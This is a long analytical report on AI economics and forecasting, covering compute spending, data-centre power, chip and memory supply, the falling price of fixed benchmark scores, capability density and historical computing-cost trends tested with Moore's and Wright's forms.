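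Sales are also growing quickly. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. But part of the demand for cloud computing comes from AI companies that are also betting on future growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has grown fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would take it from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion, nearly as much as the four technology companies are investing in 2026. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow almost as fast, or investors would have to cover a very large shortfall.

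### Electricity and data centres

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, it would grow from one gigawatt today to 28 gigawatts in 2030, comparable with the power all AI computing uses now. Companies would probably have to split training runs across many sites well before then. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across more than one site, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5.

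Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster than power, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI, because newer chips do more work per watt. The record holder in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100 GPUs. The largest training run with a public estimate, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If Colossus 2 spent nine months on one model, at 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100-equivalent and 35% utilisation, it could do

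1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds = 1.3 × 10²⁸

or 25 times as many. That is enough for two years of growth at the current rate, so companies have already built the hardware for the next step in the trend.

After that, the known plans fall short of the seven-month doubling. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about fourteen months after Colossus 2 and with 2.5 times its capacity. Doubling every seven months would require a fourfold increase. Sites of this size take about two years to build, so a larger one due to open by then would probably be under construction already. However, Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, and owners can expand sites or install newer chips.

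Construction delays are already affecting budgets. Microsoft is the most able to keep investing from its own cash flow, but in October it cut its planned investment for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside companies delivered data-centre capacity late.

### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips. In 2025 the main shortages were in high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor) and the packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI finds that manufacturers could make enough processors.

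Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only if they use a growing share of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their share can still grow. If runs stopped getting longer and these companies kept the trend going by increasing their hardware fivefold a year, while supply grew 2.5-fold, their share would double each year. It would rise from a quarter to all of the world's AI computing in two years. They could delay this by giving training a larger part of the computing they already have, but they also need that computing to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

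Epoch AI still expects the main trends in training compute and cost to continue through 2030. But its own figures on the length of training runs and chip supply fit better with slower growth, perhaps by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year by the end of the decade.

### Earlier booms and busts in the chip industry

Chip factories take years to build. Manufacturers tend to order them when chips are scarce and expensive, so the new factories open at about the same time, sometimes after demand has fallen. This produced a glut of memory chips in the mid-1980s, which led Makimoto to start looking for a cycle. Fujitsu's *The Semiconductor Industry Redefined by AI* (2026) reports that sceptics see the same pattern in today's boom and expect overcapacity to bring back the usual cycle. Optimists reply that AI is changing the whole economy and has started a longer "supercycle". As evidence of demand, Fujitsu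 cites an estimate that the number of tokens AI systems process rose fifteenfold in a year.

The industry association SEMI took a position between the two in *The Plateau Paradox* (2025). From the start of 2019 to the second quarter of 2025, spending on factory equipment rose 144% and chip sales rose 84%, but shipments of silicon wafers rose only 10%. In earlier booms, more investment had led to more production. This time manufacturers spent the money on more complex processes, and sales grew because AI chips and their memory sold at high prices.

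These figures make a glut like the earlier ones look less likely, since manufacturers had added little volume. They also show that the industry's income depends heavily on a few expensive products, and SEMI warned that a slowdown in investment by the big technology companies could undermine demand. The data are from before TSMC doubled the pace of its expansion in 2026, so they are now weaker evidence against a glut. Nvidia is also more exposed than before. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the company's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, more than a year of sales at the current rate.

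The optimists are right that people already use AI on a huge scale, but earlier booms also began with shortages, so strong demand at the peak does not show that this one is different. A better argument for optimism is that AI companies could use far more computing than they can buy, so lower prices should increase demand. That would make a bust shorter, but would not protect companies that had borrowed to buy chips at the old prices.

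OpenAI found that booms and busts in AI funding had little effect on training compute between 1959 and 2012. Researchers spent modest sums in that period, and most of the growth came from computers getting cheaper, which continued whether or not AI was popular. Most of the growth now comes from larger budgets, so the finding offers little reassurance about the effect of a future bust.

### What slower spending would do

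If price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year and runs take the same share of spending as now, training compute would grow as follows:

| Growth in spending per year | Growth in training compute per year | Doubling time | Growth from 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold (current trend for training) | 5-fold | 5 months | 625-fold |
| 70% (big companies' investment) | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 41-fold |
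| 23% (their operating cash flow) | 1.8-fold | 14 months | 11-fold |
| 5% (roughly the economy) | 1.6-fold | 19 months | 6-fold |
| none | 1.5-fold | 21 months | 5-fold |

The 70% row matches the growth rate of the AI computing supply, so it is a reasonable guess for the years after training runs reach their maximum length and share. If spending did not grow, training compute would double every 21 months, almost exactly the pace Sevilla and colleagues found for 1952 to 2010.

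At first, a sudden fall in investment would slow growth less than the table suggests. Data centres already built would keep running, and companies that still had money could buy or rent chips cheaply. But after a few years those companies would have used up the spare capacity, and growth would again depend on new spending and better chips.

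## The falling cost of a given level of AI ability

Companies spend more on each new leading model, but the price of a given level of ability falls quickly once a model has reached it. The price of a given score on common tests has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, while a dollar buys only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing on AI chips each year. Most of the fall therefore comes from better models and competition between the companies that sell them. It is harder to say whether models have a Moore's law of their own, because researchers count different things, and their estimates range from less than 2-fold to several hundredfold a year.

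### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pre-training. They measure its errors as loss, which is high if the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as developers use more training compute:

*L* = *E* + *K* / *C*^*κ*

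Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text can't be predicted perfectly. *K* is a constant, and the exponent *κ* determines how quickly the avoidable part of the loss shrinks as compute grows. This kind of relationship is called a power law. The formula applies when developers divide compute sensibly between a larger model and more training text.

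Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses an exponent of 0.063 as an example. At that value, doubling the compute removes 4% of the avoidable loss, and ten times as much removes 14%. To halve the avoidable loss, a developer needs

2^(1/0.063) ≈ 60,000

times as much compute, which takes nearly seven years at the current growth of fivefold a year. The result depends heavily on the exponent. If it were twice as large, 245 times as much would be enough, and the same growth would supply that in less than three and a half years.

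A small fall in loss can still make a large difference to what a model can do. On many tests, models do little better than guessing until their loss drops to a certain level, and then their scores rise steeply.

Lu argues that diminishing returns make repeated gains in efficiency necessary. Suppose a company uses the same amount of electricity for training every year, and the computing it gets from each unit doubles *β* times a year. After *t* years, its total computing has grown by a factor of

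1 + (2^(*βt*) − 1) / (*β* ln 2)

if it started with one year's worth. Over ten years, with the exponent still at 0.063, this gives:

| Efficiency | Growth in total computing | Avoidable loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| does not improve | 11-fold | 86% |
| doubles every 2 years | 90-fold | 75% |
| doubles every 16 months | 347-fold | 69% |

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computing needed to recognise images as well as AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. This gain in algorithmic efficiency came from better methods rather than better chips.

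Calling efficiency gains "necessary" is a little too strong for the past few years, because companies have bought much of their progress with larger budgets. Once budgets stop growing several-fold a year, more of the progress will have to come from efficiency. Lu compares these gains to Moore's law, which let chipmakers organise their work around a doubling every two years, but acknowledges that the AI industry has no agreed pace for them.

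### The price of a test score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of achieving a fixed score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls. They recovered prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (programming problems).

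Multiplying the tokens used by their prices gives the cost of running the whole test. This is a better measure than the price per token because reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, so their answers can be expensive even when each token is cheap.

Gundlach and colleagues then fitted the equation

ln(cost) = *a* + *b* ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *ct*

where *s* is the share of correct answers and *t* the time in years. The coefficient *c* shows how the cost changes for models with the same score. For their main estimates, they kept a model only if no earlier one had been both better and cheaper. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for science, 11.7-fold for mathematics and 4.7-fold for programming. The programming estimate rests on just 13 prices, and its 90% range runs from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall.

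To separate better methods from other causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies offer the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The price of open models should therefore reflect technology more than profit margins. Dividing its fall by the fall in hardware costs leaves the contribution of better methods:

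| Yearly fall | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The first row is the product of the last three. Better methods here include improved training data, mixtures of experts, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

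The threefold estimate is less certain than the close agreement between the two tests suggests. The 90% range for each test runs from about 1.5-fold to 7-fold or more. The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have achieved. They argue that buyers choose the cheapest model that is good enough, and that developers of the other models may have had other goals, such as speed. This is reasonable, but a sample limited to models with a better score or a lower price than earlier ones is bound to show some improvement.

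Gundlach and colleagues also cite measurements of energy use as support, which showed a 3.1-fold efficiency gain from 2023 to 2025 after allowing for better hardware. But if that gain took two years, it was only about 1.8-fold a year. Better methods probably cut the cost of reaching a given score by a factor of two to three each year, still faster than chips improved.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models on these tests has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running one version of its o3 model on the ARC-AGI reasoning test. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the progress they measured on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per test. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how reasoning models do better the more a user spends on running them, while any level of ability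 they have already reached soon gets cheaper.

### Ability per parameter

A model also costs less to run if it is smaller. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability developers get from each of a model's parameters, which are mainly its weights. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2.

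Xiao and colleagues trained a series of small reference models, with between 5 million and 800 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to their losses. They used larger open models to work out which test score goes with which loss. With both curves, they could start from any model's score and calculate its effective size. Among 29 open models, the logarithm of the highest density rose by about 0.007 a day, so density doubled every

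0.693 / 0.007 = 99 days

or 3.3 months. A later version with 51 models, released between February 2023 and April 2025, gave 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. That is about 11-fold a year. As an example, Xiao and colleagues cite their own group's MiniCPM, which had 2.4 billion parameters and matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier.

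Density can rise without methods becoming more efficient. A model's effective size is that of a reference model trained on one trillion tokens, so a developer can raise the density of a small model by training it on much more text. The model is cheaper to run but takes more computing to train. The effective sizes of large models are also extrapolations, since the largest reference model had fewer than a billion parameters.

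The densing law also seems to fail for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models, released from September 2023 to June 2026, on factual questions. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a given size should have gained about 15 percentage points of accuracy a year. They gained about 1.6, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A plausible reason is that one method of reasoning can solve many problems, while each fact takes up space in the model. A new small model may therefore match an older large one in mathematics but answer far fewer factual questions correctly.

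### Comparison with other technologies

In September 2026 Epoch AI published the fastest of the recent estimates, a 13-fold fall a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, followed the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the price had fallen by about 47% per quarter, and four such quarters make

1 / 0.53⁴ = 12.7

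Prices fell faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, than for games, at 7- to 10-fold.

The summary of the report, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, puts this at four times the pace of DNA sequencing and 54 times that of electricity. These ratios must compare rates on a logarithmic scale, because dividing 13 by 54 would give electricity a rising price. The rates for the other technologies then work out as follows:

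| Technology | AI's pace relative to it | Implied fall per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | – | 92% | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 times | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 6 times | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 times | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 54 times | 5% | 15 years |

The comparison favours AI in one respect, because the electricity figure is an average over a hundred years, while the detailed data on AI cover only three, with rougher evidence going back to late 2021. The price of a given level of AI ability also falls fastest when that level is new, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye's most striking example comes from the fast phase. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents per question, and less than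 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. Even 4.7-fold a year is well above the 1.9-fold implied for DNA sequencing, so AI would probably still rank first if the comparison used only its slower phase.

### Trends in ability itself

Two series track how good the best models are, regardless of cost. The task length that METR measures doubled about every seven months up to 2025, or 3.3-fold a year. Growth has probably been faster since then, but how much faster is unclear. BestHub's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus* gives a doubling time of 88.6 days, or 17-fold a year. However, it describes the doubling quantity as the time a model needs for a fixed task, which would mean models are getting slower.

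Longer tasks may also cost more. The philosopher Toby Ord found that few people had considered the question and that their guesses varied wildly, so he asked METR for its cost data. If the cost per task stayed the same while tasks became 3.3 times as long each year, the cost of having AI do an hour's worth of human work would fall by 70% a year. If the cost per task instead rose 18-fold a year, the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range for benchmarks, the cost of that hour would rise more than fivefold a year.

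Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning at 6 points a year. The rise since 2024 has been linear, not exponential, but a point on the index is not a fixed unit like a component on a chip, because the distance between two scores depends on the benchmarks and the statistical model.

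### Benchmarks, competition and short records

A benchmark stops being useful when the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Researchers then replace it with a harder one and use the scores of models tested on both to connect the old scale to the new. Errors in a few of those scores can therefore distort the whole series.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, or train them on text that happens to contain the questions. Epoch AI has warned that some models in its price data may have been tuned this way, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026). *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) checked for this problem in nine of the ten benchmarks that link the older and newer parts of an ability scale. Six behaved differently for older and newer models, as they would if questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six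 hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of Zhu's three statistical methods, it cut the estimated yearly fall in price by about half. An index can therefore rank models correctly while badly misstating the distances between them, and the same weakness could affect the slope of Epoch AI's index.

Zhu's own estimate of the fall in prices is much lower than the others. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with the ability scale and estimated that the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% range from 10% to 59%. From January to July 2026, the price did not fall.

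Zhu's figure describes the typical model on sale, while Roodman's describes the cheapest one that reaches a given score. A customer who switches whenever a cheaper model appears will see prices fall much faster than one who buys typical models. Zhu also measured the price per token, while Roodman measured the cost of answering the questions. When Zhu tried to estimate the cost of a completed task, the data did not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against Roodman's result because Zhu had token counts from only one point in time and covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's data that were the cheapest at their level.

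Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a better one at a similar price, so an index that follows individual models falls only 7% a year. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued that the American price index for microprocessors has the same weakness.

Prices also depend on profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level of ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In a comment on their summary, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investor subsidies may explain part of the fall. Open models are the best evidence against subsidies as the main explanation. Their prices fell more than fourfold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' main sample, and the companies that run them compete on price and in many cases did not develop them. Another reader pointed out that businesses also pay for retries, checks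 and a person to approve the result, and these costs probably fall more slowly.

With so few years of data, even the method of fitting a trend line can change the result. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fitted the same prices on one coding benchmark in three ways. The halving time was 2.4 months (a 31-fold fall a year) assuming all the scatter was in the prices, 1.0 month (3,200-fold) assuming it was all in the dates, and 1.4 months (370-fold) assuming it was in both. Epoch AI's earlier *LLM inference price trends* found that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of ability, though the fastest fall had lasted less than a year.

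The evidence so far supports the claim that a given level of AI ability has become several times cheaper each year since about 2022, for buyers who always choose the cheapest suitable model. This is a more modest claim than a Moore's law for models, which would need one quantity that everyone measures in the same way and a rate that holds for decades.

### Reasoning models as a second S-curve

Epoch AI's index has risen faster since September 2024, which looks like one S-curve taking over from another. Until then, developers had improved language models mainly with more pre-training. For reasoning models, they added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the steps that led to correct answers. They also let the model write more before it answers.

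Pre-training could still improve models, however. Under a power law, each doubling of compute removes the same percentage of the avoidable loss, so progress never suddenly stops. Developers also still pre-train every reasoning model before teaching it to reason. The two methods therefore work together, like the larger chips, finer lines and cleverer designs that Moore counted in 1975. Microprocessors, by contrast, replaced the older circuits in minicomputers.

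If gains from reasoning depend on ever longer answers, they could slow sooner than gains from pre-training. The cost of running the best models has risen at least threefold a year, while the supply of AI computing grows about 2.5-fold a year. But Gundlach and colleagues found that progress in mathematics and programming depended much less on higher spending than progress in science did. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved the models themselves, which would leave more room for further gains.

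OpenAI fully released GPT-3, a product of large-scale pre-training, in November 2021, and its first reasoning models followed less than three years later. DeepSeek's competing reasoning model, R1, was in Zhu's price data by February 2025, five months after o1-preview. By contrast, new transistors and EUV lithography took 13 to 34 years to get from the laboratory to the factory. A new training method can spread within months because it is software and runs on chips that companies already own.

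As with computer classes, the interval depends on what you count as a new technology. AlexNet in 2012, GPT-3 in 2020 and o1-preview in 2024 give intervals of eight and four years, but two intervals are too few to establish a cycle. If all large neural networks count as one technology, nothing has replaced it in the fourteen years since AlexNet.

The short intervals still matter for hardware because models are more likely to change before a new chip is ready. A chip that engineers began designing in 2023, when pre-training was the main source of progress, would have reached data centres after reasoning models had made text generation a much larger part of the work. If new methods keep arriving every three or four years, most chips will have to run at least one that their designers did not know about.

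## A century of computing costs, and tests of trend forecasting

Price records for AI ability go back only a few years, too short a time to show whether such trends last. Records of the cost of computing go back more than 150 years, to clerks who calculated by hand. That cost began to fall quickly only around 1945, and the pace has varied a great deal since. Researchers have tested how well past trends predict later costs for computing and dozens of other technologies. Simple extrapolation did fairly well, but its errors grow quickly as forecasts reach further ahead, and nobody has tested it properly on technologies whose production stopped growing.

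### The cost of a calculation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices, from adding machines to personal computers. He assigned a speed of 1 to a person with pencil and paper, who takes roughly 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. For early machines, he used the time they took to add, and assumed that machines with no multiplication function multiplied by repeated addition. For electronic computers up to the 1970s, he used a formula that also included memory and input and output time, and for later computers he used standard sets of test programs.

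An index that chains together different tests could drift over time. To check for this, Nordhaus had an ordinary Dell computer run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index, which is very close for such a long chain. He then worked out the cost of each calculation from the price of the machine, spread over its working life, plus operating costs.

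Between 1850 and 2006 the inflation-adjusted cost fell about 7 trillion-fold, nearly all of it after 1945. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs reported that a clerk with its adding machine was six times as fast as one without. As late as 1946, an abacus champion in Tokyo added columns of numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator needed 120. A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. Converted from logarithmic rates to ordinary percentages, the estimates are:

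| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| before 1945 | 0.6% (not clearly different from zero) | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

Computing costs had already been falling quickly for twenty years when Moore made his forecast. They fell unevenly while Moore's law held, and Nordhaus found a slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s that he could not explain.

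The data before 1945 are weak. Only 12 of the 32 early technologies had figures he considered reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine differed by up to a factor of three. But a threefold error would change the average rate for 1850–1945 by only about 1.2 percentage points a year, too little to hide a fast decline. Recent rates depend more on the choice of test. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose 86% a year on his index and 68% on a test designed for personal computers.

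In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) continued the work to 2022, using the prices of processors instead of whole computers. They found that costs kept falling rapidly, though more slowly from the mid-2010s. The speed of a single task began to level off around 2005, when clock speeds stalled, but the total work done by all of a processor's cores kept growing at its old pace for another ten years. These dates are approximate because Coyle and Hampton allowed the trend to change only in 2005 and 2015.

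### Kurzweil's five technologies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, saw a single accelerating curve in similar data. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from the whole twentieth century. He counted the integrated circuits of Moore's law as the fifth technology to sustain the growth, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He argued that each technology improves exponentially until it has no potential left, and then another replaces it. He also thought that growth was speeding up, with speed per $1,000 doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

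The early part of Kurzweil's curve conflicts with Nordhaus's longer study. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 gives a 10,000-fold improvement, whereas Nordhaus's rates give about 12-fold. Part of the difference comes from ending the period in 1950, after the first electronic computers, which makes a flat stretch followed by a jump look like steady growth. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of machines. Kurzweil describes his 49 as "famous", and a machine is more likely to become famous if it was ahead of its time. Nordhaus used every device for which he could find a price and a measure of performance. The selection matters because Kurzweil, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), treats the curve as proof that the "Singularity", in which people merge with far greater machine intelligence, is inevitable.

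The list of five technologies is also open to question. In Nordhaus's data, relay computers start in 1939, vacuum tubes in 1942, transistors in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971. Relays had hardly had time to reach their limits when vacuum tubes arrived three years later. Grouping relays with the older calculators would give four technologies, and separating microprocessors from earlier chips would give six. The fastest fall in costs came after 1985, from improving microprocessors rather than replacing them.

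Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and that another technology would then keep growth going. He was roughly right about the date, since Intel's two-year schedule broke down after 2014. But transistors never got that small, and no other kind of switch has replaced them. Growth hasn't accelerated either. The price-performance of AI chips doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years, more slowly than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. The record supports only the weaker claim that computing has kept getting cheaper since 1945 through several changes of technology.

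### Moore's form and Wright's form

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. This is Wright's law. Moore's law, applied to costs in general, makes the cost depend on time instead:

Moore's form: cost = *B* e^(−*mt*)

Wright's form: cost = *B x*^(−*w*)

Here *t* is time, *x* is cumulative production, and *B*, *m* and *w* are constants for each technology. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, the two forms give the same curve, with

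*m* = *w* × *g*

as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Transistors are a good example. In data from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, *w* is 0.849, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 44%. Production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.582 a year, and 0.849 × 0.582 is 0.494. The measured fall in cost was 0.498, or 39% a year.

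Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both forms and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, beer and memory chips. They fitted each formula only to data from before a chosen past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's form did best, but Moore's was close behind and was clearly worse only over long periods. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. The choice of formula mattered little overall, because errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

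Wright's form also had an advantage because the researchers used actual production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Lafond and colleagues gave it the same advantage in a test on 51 technologies, and it did only slightly better than Moore's form. When a forecast assumes that production will keep growing as before, there is little reason to prefer Wright's form.

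The two forms have different implications for policy and investment. If experience makes production cheaper, buying more of a technology speeds up its progress. But lower prices also increase sales, so production could rise as costs fall even if experience had no effect. Nagy and colleagues could not settle the matter because their data included too few technologies whose production stopped growing exponentially.

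### How forecast errors grow

A forecast is more useful with a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated one by treating costs as a random walk with drift:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + *μ* + shock

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random amount that differs each year. If costs followed a fixed trend line, they would return to it after a bad year. In a random walk they do not, so each forecast starts from the latest cost and the effects of later shocks add up. The expected squared error of the logarithm is approximately

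*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a shock, *τ* the number of years ahead and *m* the number of past yearly changes. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. With five past changes, the typical error is 1.1*K* after one year, 3.2*K* after five and 10*K* after twenty.

Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond added a correction because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

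They then forecast the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. Their corrected formula gives these prices in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Middle forecast | Range with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.13 to $1.30 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

In Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar panel prices, the top of the range for 2030 is about 60 times the bottom. They gave a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, although prices had fallen for decades.

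These ranges are probably too narrow for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to leave out.

### Short records for AI

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. On average, *K* is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the logarithmic rate of improvement. If AI chips behave like the other technologies, this relationship gives a rough margin of error for forecasts of their price-performance, which has improved by about 32% a year since the early 2010s. At that rate, it would be 16 times as high after ten years. With 13 years of data, the true figure has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 4 and 59. In the three years since 2023, the rate was 49% a year. A forecast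 from those years alone gives a 54-fold increase, with a range from 4 to about 780.

More frequent measurements would not narrow these ranges much. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last values, so a quarterly series over three years gives no better an estimate than a yearly one.

The data series for AI ability are also short. METR's record of task lengths starts in 2019. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* extends the organisation's capabilities index back to March 2022, which required adding an older result for GPT-3.5. Short records have already misled forecasters. OpenAI used six years of data to estimate that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, but that trend stopped almost as soon as the estimate was published.

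### Tests of AI forecasts

The best recent test covers a single year. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
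| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts of ability were good, with two nearly exact and two clearly too low. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast of them can be, but revenue has no such limit.

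Forecasters who expected sudden acceleration did worse. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves extremely quickly. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The project had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the best score was still 81% at the end.

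Predictions of single events have a longer record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made since 2018: 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how bold the predictions were. None of these tests shows how well AI trends predict outcomes five or ten years ahead, the period that matters for chip factories and data centres.

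### If spending on AI slows

Moore's form and Wright's give the same forecast for AI chips only while production keeps growing at its present rate. The computing power of the chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year, and price-performance by 32%. If Wright's form holds, then

*w* = ln 1.32 / ln 2.5 = 0.30

so each doubling of cumulative production makes computing 19% cheaper. Slower spending then has two effects. Companies buy fewer chips, and because manufacturers gain experience more slowly, each dollar also buys less computing than it otherwise would. In logarithmic rates,

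growth of production = growth of spending + growth of price-performance

growth of price-performance = *w* × growth of production

and combining the two gives

growth of price-performance = *w* / (1 − *w*) × growth of spending

The present rates imply that spending grows by 89% a year. The other rows use the recent growth of the big technology companies' investment, the growth of their operating cash flow, and rough growth of the economy:

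| Growth in spending per year | Price-performance, Moore's form | Price-performance, Wright's form | Gain over ten years, Wright's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 32% a year | 32% a year | 16-fold |
| 70% | 32% a year | 26% a year | 10-fold |
| 23% | 32% a year | 9% a year | 2.5-fold |
| 5% | 32% a year | 2% a year | 1.2-fold |

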